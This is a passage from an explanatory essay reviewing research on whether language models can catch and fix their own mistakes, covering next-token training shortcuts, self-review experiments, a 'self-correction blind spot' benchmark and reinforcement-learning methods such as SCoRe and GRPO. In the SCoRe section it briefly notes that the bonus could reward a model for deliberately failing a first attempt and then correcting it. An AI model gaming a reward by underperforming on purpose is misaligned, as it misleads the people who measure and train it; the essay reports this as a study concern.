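Under teacher forcing, however, the model already sees 8 and 41 when it has to predict 17, and it sees 17 as well when it has to predict 60, so it can get both right without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, the later points no longer help it learn to trace an arm. Only the 41 still does, and it helps little, because working it out from the goal takes three backward lookups in a row. An error in any of them makes the answer wrong, so a nearly correct procedure does no better than a guess. If each lookup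 had ten candidate operations, there would be 1,000 combinations and nothing to indicate which were close.

The researchers trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and a Mamba model on 200,000 such graphs until each fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right arm about as often as chance, or 20% of the time for five arms. When the researchers inserted a wrong first point, the models almost always followed that arm to its tip, which shows that they had learned to look up the next point but not to choose the right arm.

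The model fails at the first decision, so LeCun's compounding errors aren't the cause. His formula assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor, which it hasn't in this task. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the failure to the mismatch between training and use described earlier, because the model gets the first choice wrong and then continues from its own mistake.

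Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no added procedure for checking and backtracking could recover a plan from such a model. That seems a little too strong in practice for this task, since a program that checked whether the path reached the goal would find the right arm out of five within a few attempts. But the program would be using trial and error rather than planning, and with ten such choices in a row and no feedback until the end, it would have almost ten million paths to try.

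They tried two remedies. The first hid the correct path during training by replacing it with a meaningless filler token, so the model had to predict every point from the graph alone. Models usually couldn't learn this, but on some of the easier graphs they did, learning the points nearest the goal first. The second remedy had the model write the path backwards, and then even models trained from scratch learned the task. The reversed version still uses teacher forcing and still generates one token at a time, so neither by itself prevents a model from learning the task. The failure comes from requiring the answer before the steps that lead to it. A model that traced the arm back from the goal in its written reasoning before giving the path would avoid this failure in much the same way.

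### How fragile the failure is

Frydenlund showed in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that a transformer with suitable weights can solve the star task, and that the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of an arm's length. Frydenlund then confirmed in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) that small transformers fail at the original task even on a graph of nine points, and found several slight changes that let them learn it.

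Hiding or scrambling part of the correct path during training worked. So did picking the goal from anywhere along the arm instead of always using the tip, and mixing arms of different lengths. These changes all keep next-token prediction and teacher forcing, and some leave the cheat fully available. Frydenlund argues that they work by giving the model easier versions of the same problem. When the goal is only two steps from the start, one backward lookup finds the right arm, and the model can build up to longer arms from there.

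None of the changes worked well as the graphs grew, and the largest graphs tested had five arms or 15 points per arm. Frydenlund reports that Saparov and colleagues found a similar limit with more varied graphs, even when the model wrote out its search. Writing out intermediate steps didn't always help on the star task either. In one set of 80 trials, the models first had to pair the start of each arm with its tip, and only four trials succeeded. Frydenlund takes this as evidence that the difficulty lies in tracing an arm through a shuffled list and has little to do with planning.

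These experiments refute the claim that next-token training cannot teach a choice that requires looking ahead. Training may still fail to teach such a choice when the data contains no easier versions of it. Ordinary text probably provides more of these easier versions than the star task does, because it includes problems of widely varying length and difficulty. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same failure would affect story writing, where an author has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but they didn't test this.

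### Finished text hides the repairs

Ordinary text has few good examples of recovering from a mistake, because writers correct most of their mistakes before anyone else reads them. A textbook contains the proof that worked but not the failed attempts, and a published program seldom comes with an account of how its author found the bugs. The mistakes that remain are mostly ones the author missed, so the text after them continues as though nothing were wrong. A model that imitated such text faithfully would learn to do the same. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that a history of wrong sums led models to produce more of them.

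Exceptions include forum threads, transcripts of speech, laboratory notebooks and the revision histories of software. But in many of these, another person or a failed test reveals the mistake, so they are better examples of responding to criticism than of noticing an error unprompted. They also show people's mistakes, which may differ from a model's.

Even a perfect example of self-correction can train a model to make the error as well as to correct it. If a text reads "17 × 24 is 398. No, it's 408," next-token training rewards the model for predicting 398 as well as the correction, unless the developers exclude the wrong answer from the loss. The most important token, "No", is one among many that are easy to predict. Suppose such a retraction occurs once in 10,000 tokens and the model gives it a probability of only one in 1,000. The loss on that token is 6.9, but it adds less than 0.001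 to the average loss per token. Training would therefore put little pressure on the network to devote much of its capacity to predicting retractions. This is only analogous to the star task, but in both cases the decision that matters is a tiny part of what the model has to predict.

Imitating finished text therefore teaches a model some self-correction, but only weakly. The small Llama model described earlier, for example, retracted a false statement about Apple. The weakness comes from the data, which developers can change. The Olmo team's second batch of training text already included worked reasoning, and a model can also train on its own attempts, which contain the kinds of mistakes it makes.

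### Predicting several tokens at once

If looking only one token ahead allows shortcuts, an obvious response is to make the model look further. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, describe the usual form of multi-token prediction. The main body of the network summarises the text so far as a vector $h_t$, and $k$ separate output heads each predict one of the next $k$ tokens from it:

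$$P(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+k} \mid x_{\le t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(x_{t+i} \mid h_t)$$

At the start of the star, a model trained this way has to predict 17 and 60 before it has seen 41. It can no longer do this by looking up one edge, so the later points provide useful training again. Frydenlund tested several versions of this idea on the star task. The best one trained the model to rank the remaining points of the path above all other points, in the order they would appear.

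The formula treats the future tokens as independent once $h_t$ is known, which makes it a poor way to generate text. If the next two words are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles", independent heads would produce "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. But developers can drop the extra heads after training and generate one token at a time, so the method changes what the model learns but not how it generates text. Wyatt and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, which appeared earlier in the running-total experiments, under this heading.

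Evidence from ordinary language tasks is positive but modest. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a compressed summary of the next four tokens as well as the next token. In models of up to 1.5 billion weights, this method matched the largest standard model with 76% of the training tokens. Adding it to an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights raised the average score on four benchmarks by only 0.4 points, and neither result measures self-correction.

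In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023), Du, Mei and Eisner let the model use possible continuations when choosing a token. Their model beat larger ordinary transformers on several tasks, but they warn that on some of these tasks the benefit may have come from the extra computation rather than from information in the continuations.

### Evidence that ordinary models plan ahead

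Models trained in the ordinary way also look ahead to some extent. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a LessWrong post by one of the researchers behind a study of Claude, explains why. A model asked what to call someone who studies the stars should answer "An astronomer". To predict "An" instead of "A", it needs some information about the word that follows. So next-token training rewards looking ahead wherever a later word affects an earlier one.

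*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. In an example described in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the second line had to rhyme with "grab it". By the line break, before writing any of the second line, the model already represented the word "rabbit", which would end it. When the researchers suppressed the planned word at the line break and inserted another, the line ended differently. The same intervention at other positions had no effect, which is good evidence that the model was using the plan.

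The finding doesn't fully generalize to other models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui examined the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple statistical probe could read the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But when they altered that activity, only the 27-billion-weight Gemma model depended on it. A network can carry information about a future word without using it to choose the words in between. The same caution applies to an earlier result, cited by Wyatt and colleagues, in which probes of a 6-billion-weight model could predict two or three tokens ahead.

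Next-token training teaches some models to plan a rhyme but fails on a graph of nine points. Frydenlund's account suggests a reason. Text contains many small cases, such as choosing between "a" and "an", in which looking one or two words ahead helps a little, while the original star task has none. If that is right, models should plan best where easy and hard cases of the same kind are both common in their training data. The rhyme experiments cover plans of about one line of verse, so they don't show whether a model can organise a long argument in advance.

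### Next-token models and whole-sequence scoring

Some critics would replace next-token prediction with a model that scores complete texts. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) defines both kinds of model, and it takes only a few lines of algebra to connect them. Let $R(x)$ be the score of a complete text $x$, and make the text's probability proportional to $e^{R(x)}$. For any opening $y$, let $W(y)$ be the sum of $e^{R(x)}$ over all complete texts that begin with $y$. The probability that token $v$ comes next is then

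$$p(v \mid y) = \frac{W(y\,v)}{W(y)}$$

Suppose the only possible answers to the question about the stars are "an astronomer", with a weight $e^{R(x)}$ of 8, and "a stargazer" and "a scientist", with weights of 1 each. Then "an" should come first with a probability of 8/10. Each later token's probability is a similar ratio, and multiplying the ratios along a text leaves only the text's weight divided by the total weight. The next-token model therefore gives every text the same probability as the whole-sequence model. Conversely, the log-probability that a next-token model gives to a text is itself a score for the whole text.

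Du, Mei and Eisner suggest training a model that scores whole sequences and then distilling it into a next-token model. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) describes a method for training an autoregressive network to score whole sequences, and reports less incoherence on two language tasks and one vision task.

Perfect next-token probabilities therefore already take account of the text as a whole, but they can be hard to calculate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ ways to write the next 20, and a network has to estimate the sum of their probabilities in one forward pass of fixed depth. That is easy for a phrase like "an astronomer". For the first line of a difficult proof, the exact probability depends on which proofs succeed, so the network would have to solve much of the problem before writing a word. Written reasoning removes that demand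 by letting the model explore before it commits to an answer, but the model then has to recognise when its exploration has gone wrong.

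## Can a language model find its own mistakes without help?

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models improved their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that much of the improvement came from something other than the review.

The method prompts the model three times, first with a question, then with a request to review its answer, and finally with the question again and the review included. A second round repeats the last two prompts. In some earlier experiments, software had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process when they matched. Huang and colleagues ran the method with this check and then without it, on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

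| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, with answer key | Two rounds, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the answer key, accuracy can't fall, because the model revises only wrong answers. Even random guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA to about 88%. Each question has five options, so guessing among the four remaining ones would find the right answer within two rounds half the time.

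Without the answer key, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, and accuracy was lower after two rounds in every test. Some drops were tiny, such as GPT-4 Turbo's fall on GSM8K from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200, when the researchers simply asked it to verify its answer and explain. But no wording they tried produced a gain. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and it changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning.

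They also explained two other apparent successes. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another did better than a single copy, but a debate that produced nine responses scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine responses scored 88.2%. On a writing task with set constraints, the review prompt had described the task more fully than the first prompt. When the first prompt contained the full description, a single answer scored 81.8%, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%.

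### When another round of review makes things worse

The recovery model described earlier also applies to rounds of review. Let $K$ be the share of right answers that a model keeps in a round and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Accuracy then changes according to

$$A_{t+1} = K A_t + F(1-A_t)$$

and settles at $F/(1-K+F)$. If a model keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones, its accuracy settles at 0.20/0.25, or 80%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% after one round and 69% after two. One that starts at 90% drops to 87.5% and then to about 85.6%, because it has nine right answers to lose for every wrong one it might fix. To gain anything at that fix rate, it would have to keep about 98% of its right answers.

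Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They estimated the two rates from a single round, and the formula predicted accuracy over five rounds quite closely. They also gave Llama sets of first answers ranging from all wrong to all right, and its accuracy always ended up at the same level. They call this level an upper bound, but a model that starts above it falls to it.

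The formula assumes that both rates stay constant from round to round, as they nearly did for Llama. This is less likely when some questions are too hard for the model, since it would fix the easy mistakes first and its fix rate would then fall. Yang and colleagues also showed the model only its latest answer in each round, so it couldn't build on earlier reviews.

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured both rates for a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model used chain-of-verification, in which a model writes questions to test its answer, answers them and then revises. The formula converts these rates into a settling level to compare with the model's score before any review.

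| Test | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy would settle at | Score without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6% | 8.1% | 79.6% | 32.3% |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step factual questions) | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.6% | 88.3% |

Across the three tests together, Claude fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones, which gives a settling level of 84.5%. That fix rate is about twice the one in the 80% example, though Claude also spoiled somewhat more of the right answers. On two of the three tests, review at these rates would add less than a point. Only GPQA leaves much room for improvement, and its starting scores look suspiciously low. They averaged 18.6% across all the models tested, while guessing would give 25% on GPQA's usual four options, so something like the answer format may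 have lowered those scores. The rates may also overstate Claude's ability to correct itself, because the answers it reviewed came from several models, not just Claude.

Tie and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length gained little from added review, and suggest that these models already check their work as they write. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that a model with a high starting score may already be close to its settling level.

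The fix rate may be lower for accurate models. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked each to review the solutions it had got wrong. Li did not measure how many right answers the models would have kept, but the formula gives the share they would need to keep for a round of review to leave accuracy unchanged.

| Model | Starting accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers it must keep to break even |
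|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (27%) | 86% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29%) | 88% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (17%) | 99% |

Li calls it a paradox that the most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its mistakes. But that model made only 30 mistakes, too few to show that its fix rate is truly lower. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other models' rates. If the effect is real, it isn't very surprising, because a model that solves 94% of the problems has only its hardest ones left to fix. Li's explanation is that strong models misread problems or reason wrongly, while weak ones make arithmetic slips that are easy to repair. But Li relied on the models to classify their own mistakes, which assumes some of the ability that the experiment was testing.

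Noticing a mistake and fixing it were also only loosely related. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 labeled 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and Haiku only 10%, yet they fixed similar shares. GPT-3.5's figure means little, because every solution in the test was wrong and a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Haiku's is more informative, because it fixed more mistakes than it had noticed, presumably by working through the problem again and getting a different result.

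### The same mistake in two places

When a model leaves a mistake in place, it may lack the knowledge to correct it, or it may have that knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and software inserts "The answer is 3" as the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The two versions differ only in the marker that shows whose text it is. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user but ends its own reply without correcting the same mistake.

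The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school problems with a planted error in the reasoning, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui defines a model's blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the mistake is in the model's own text}}{\text{accuracy when the mistake is in the user's text}}$$

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without a reasoning mode and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable closed model.

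The 64.5% figure is not the share of their own mistakes that models miss in ordinary use. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the models as the user's mistakes. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have known enough to catch some of the rest, so these figures are a minimum for the share of uncorrected mistakes that a model had the knowledge to catch.

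Adding the word "Wait" after the planted mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, about the same as its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. The models therefore already had the ability to correct these mistakes. But every item in the benchmark contains a mistake, so it doesn't test whether "Wait" also makes models change correct answers. In the terms used above, "Wait" greatly increases $F$, but its effect on $K$ is unknown. A user who adds it only after wrong answers is also giving the model outside help.

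Tsui traces the blind spot to the text that developers use after pretraining. In four common collections of instruction data, at least half the examples contain no word such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. That is only a correlation, so Tsui also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. The blind spot shrank by 76%, even though the tests were mostly mathematical and more than 98% of the examples were not. This is good evidence that post-training data causes much of the problem, and it fits the earlier point that finished text leaves out its author's corrections. The retrained Llama still generates one token at a time, so token-by-token generation can't explain the part of the blind spot that disappeared.

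Tsui also found signs of the effect in the internal activity of two small models. Tsui recorded how a model's activity differed between the two versions of the task, then subtracted that difference at one layer while the model processed its own mistake, and the model corrected itself more often. "Wait" barely changes activity in that direction, so the word seems to work through a different mechanism.

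### Recovering in the middle of a solution

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion from a similar experiment. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model then altered them, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division, and the first model continued as though the altered text were its own.

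| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution uses 1.5. Llama, which was not trained specifically as a reasoning model, continues with 1.5 for a sentence, then writes that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculates.

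The main difference from Tsui's experiment is where the mistake occurs. Silver and colleagues put it near the beginning, when the model still has most of the solution to write and will probably need the altered number again. The question often contains the correct number, which contradicts the altered one. In Tsui's trivial items and school problems, the mistake has already led to a wrong answer. A typical reply ends there, so the model would have to reconsider an answer that looks final.

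The studies also report their results against different baselines, which makes them look further apart than they are. Both tested Llama 3.3 70B on altered school problems. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, it did 45% as well with the alteration as without it. In Tsui's, it did 31% as well after its own mistake as after the user's. In both, the model recovered from some planted mistakes but missed many others.

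Reasoning models did far better in both experiments, and Tsui found that their blind spot was small or even negative. R1's results largely rebut the claim that an autoregressive model can't retract what it has written. QwQ's recovery was more fragile, falling from 66% to 24% when another model wrote the opening of the solution, apparently because the unfamiliar style did not trigger its usual checking.

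Planted mistakes are probably easier to find than natural ones, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. An altered number stands out because the model would seldom have written it, whereas a natural mistake was probable enough for the model to write.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

If the blind spot followed from autoregressive generation itself, better training data would not be enough to remove it. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, present a theory that ties the two closely together. Let $h_t$ be the model's internal state at step $t$, and let $J_t$ describe how a tiny change in one state alters the next. Multiplying these over $T$ steps gives

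$$F_T = J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_2 \, J_1$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ of $F_T$ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If $F_T$ acts repeatedly on a small disturbance, the disturbance dies away when $\rho$ is below 1 and can persist or grow otherwise. By the central theorem, a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. The theorem assumes that each state equals the previous one plus a smooth update, that the $J_t$ are bounded, and that the largest eigenvalue is unique.

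These assumptions imply the standard result about growing and shrinking disturbances, but not the link to self-correction. The proof assumes that a growing disturbance makes a mistake undetectable, although a larger disturbance might instead be easier to notice. It also treats a user's mistake as text and a model's own mistake as a disturbance of its internal state, whereas Tsui inserted both as text. And in a transformer, the running sum that the theory relies on goes from layer to layer within one position, not from one token to the next.

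A second theorem gives how strongly a word such as "Wait" must disturb the state to trigger a correction. The threshold is $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, which is zero or negative whenever $\rho \geq 1$. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the theorem is vacuous in that range, but their first theorem puts the blind spot there. To reproduce Tsui's result they use $\rho = 0.95, $ a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. They report $\rho$ above 1 for ordinary models and below 1 for reasoning models, but the two groups differ in many other ways. The theory gives little reason to doubt Tsui's explanation that the blind spot comes from training data.

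### Generating thoughts and assessing them

In the 2025 LessWrong post *10 year timelines remain unlikely despite deepseek and o3*, Rafael Harth divides intelligence into two capabilities, producing thoughts and assessing them. Language models went from worse than human to better than human at producing thoughts within a few years, but Harth thinks they have nothing comparable for assessing them. Harth argues that because improving only one of the two brings diminishing returns, human-level AI is further off than many people think.

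The argument rests on the belief that the brain uses very different algorithms for the two jobs. Harth admits that the post doesn't try to justify this. One commenter replied that transformers already handle language, vision and games, so there is no obvious reason assessment should need another architecture. Another thought that the cortex is mostly uniform and has little special machinery for assessment. Harth agreed that much of the disagreement depends on this point.

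A language model can judge its own answers without a separate assessor, since it can write a judgement as easily as any other text. But it uses the same weights to write an answer and to judge it, so if it misunderstands a concept, the misunderstanding can cause a mistake and then make the mistake look right. Asking the model again won't help in that case, just as voting fails when every vote is wrong in the same way.

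Harth also pointed out that DeepSeek's reasoning model kept rechecking steps it had already got right, and took this as a sign that its reasoning would scale badly to long arguments. A commenter replied that the model's training gave it no reason to be brief, and compared it to a student who finishes a three-hour exam in one hour and sensibly spends the other two checking. Both readings fit the behaviour. Checking everything is wasteful but harmless as long as the model keeps its right answers.

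### What models know about their own errors

A model with no internal assessor could predict whether its answers are right only from how hard the questions look. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tests this with a game adapted from animal experiments. The model is first shown how well a simulated teammate does on 50 questions. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's correct answers. Ackerman had already measured the model's performance on the same questions, and controlled statistically for visible signs of difficulty.

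The 17 models still had some information about their own chances of answering correctly. They tended to pass on questions they were actually less sure of, but the correlation never went above about 0.5, so a model's uncertainty accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation in its choices. The models also relied heavily on how hard the question looked. Models with later release dates clearly tended to do better.

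A second game gave weaker results. A model received a message that its previous answer was wrong, but didn't see that answer, and had to give a different one. A model that could predict what it would have said would avoid repeating it. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did this on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies, such as choosing at random, couldn't explain. Ackerman thinks post-training plays a key role in the difference.

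These results contradict the claim that models have no internal signal of their own reliability, but self-correction requires more. A model may have low confidence on a question as a whole without being able to identify which line of its solution is wrong, and it may have high confidence in an answer that comes from a misunderstanding.

There is less direct evidence about the newest models, because most controlled tests of unaided review use models from 2023 to 2025. One exception is *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study in which six frontier models judged the age of a text's author. Their confidence did not match their accuracy. A model's later explanation of an error could also conflict with its accuracy and confidence in separate sessions on the same task. The models were better at choosing between given answers than at judging without options, so multiple-choice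 tests may overstate their knowledge. This is a single, unusual task, and unlike a sum or a proof, a guess at an author's age contains no contradiction to find. Still, the results suggest that a model's fluent explanation of a mistake is poor evidence that it has understood the mistake.

Harth's argument is therefore most convincing as a claim about degree. Models can assess their own work, but less well than they can produce it, and least well when a mistake comes from a misunderstanding. Tsui's results with a retrained Llama suggest that part of this gap comes from what developers have rewarded. Models learned to give clean answers from instruction data, and training one of them on a few thousand examples of messier reasoning was enough to change how it handled its own mistakes.

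## How reinforcement learning trains self-correction

Tsui's retrained Llama learned to correct itself by copying another model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning a model practises on its own attempts instead.

### Learning from scored attempts

Suppose a model answers the question "What is 17 × 24?" 16 times. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it ends in 408 and 0 if it doesn't. The training software then moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward $J$, called the policy gradient:

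$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an attempt, $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities, and the advantage $A(y)$ measures how much better the attempt did than average. The formula follows from the definition of the average reward $J$, which is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$ over all possible attempts. The gradient of $\pi_\theta(y)$ equals $\pi_\theta(y)$ times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of $J$ is also an average over attempts, which the software can estimate from 16 of them. Subtracting the average reward makes the estimate less noisy.

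*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

If, for example, ten of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29.

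| Attempt | Number | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 408 at once | 8 | +6.2 |
| Writes 398, then retracts it | 2 | +1.5 |
| Writes 398 and carries on | 6 | −7.7 |

The eight attempts containing 398 add up to −6.2, so the slip becomes less likely. Among those attempts, the ones that retract 398 have a positive total and the ones that carry on have a negative total, so retraction becomes more likely once 398 has been written. In the two-state model of recovery, $e$ falls and $r$ rises. By contrast, next-token training on a written retraction makes both the slip and the retraction more likely, and the training text contains 398 only if somebody has written it.

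The signal is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A pointless recheck in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that made it succeed. The table also shows that as slips become rarer, the model gets fewer chances to practise recovering from them.

### Why copying corrections failed

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this tension in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition problems from the MATH benchmark, then told it that there might be an error and asked it to try again. The model had no outside help during the test.

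The researchers first tried fine-tuning on two sets of examples, one of the model's own successful corrections and one pairing wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding cases in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The last two columns of the table give shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
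|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. The first was a mismatch between training and use. As fine-tuning on pairs went on, the model got better at correcting the fixed set of first attempts in its training data but worse at correcting the new ones it was producing. Ross and Bagnell had described the same problem in imitation learning. The second cause was that the models learned to leave their first attempts almost unchanged.

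Training on fresh attempts removes the mismatch, but ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach the model to correct itself. The first and second attempts both improved, but the gap between them didn't widen, because a model can earn full reward on the training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

SCoRe has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalizes the model for changing how it makes the first, so the model keeps making its old mistakes while it learns to fix them. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$ to the second, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards. With $\alpha = 2$, turning a wrong answer into a right one adds 2 to the reward, turning a right answer into a wrong one subtracts 2, and leaving the result unchanged adds nothing. Summed over both attempts, this would reward a model for deliberately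 failing the first and then correcting it. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first attempts improved by more than seven points.

Training turned an 11.2-point drop in MATH accuracy between the first and second attempts into a 4.4-point rise, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. On HumanEval, a programming test, most of the improvement came from fixing more wrong answers. The share of problems fixed rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share spoiled fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. After training, the model scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second. Leaving out either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the 4.4-point rise on MATH.

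These models are old, and SCoRe trained only one round of revision. But it showed that a language model could learn to review its work without help at test time. Huang and colleagues had found that prompting alone did not achieve this.

### Longer answers and more second thoughts

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by asking the base model DeepSeek-V3 to reason before answering and rewarding it for right answers in the right format. It sampled 16 attempts at each question. At this stage, it did not directly encourage correction or show the model examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

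The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and in more of them it checked its work and changed its approach. *DeepSeek-R1* counts ten words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and reports a five- to sevenfold rise in their use. In one algebra problem, the model squares an equation twice, writes "Wait, wait. Wait.", and starts again from the beginning.

Longer answers contain more of most words, so the count overstates how much the model's behavior changed. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. The surge in "wait" may be due as much to the higher limit as to what the model learned.

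R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. R1's recovery from planted errors, described earlier, therefore results from both methods.

Base models already show some of these habits. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) print a 7-billion-weight Qwen base model's answer to a question about how many residents of a town own four items. The model first gets −88/3, then writes that a number of residents can't be negative. Its second attempt ends in a false equation, and its third reaches the right answer, 73. The researchers picked this answer by hand from 2,048 samples on the hardest questions, so it shows that the habit exists but not that it is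 common. Silver and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from recoveries in models without reasoning training.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase backtracking. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length, and its use of words such as "wait" and "actually" fell by half. Its accuracy didn't change on problems that it finished both before and after training. Whether training increases or reduces backtracking depends on whether the backtracking earns reward or only uses up the token limit.

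### How a rare habit takes over

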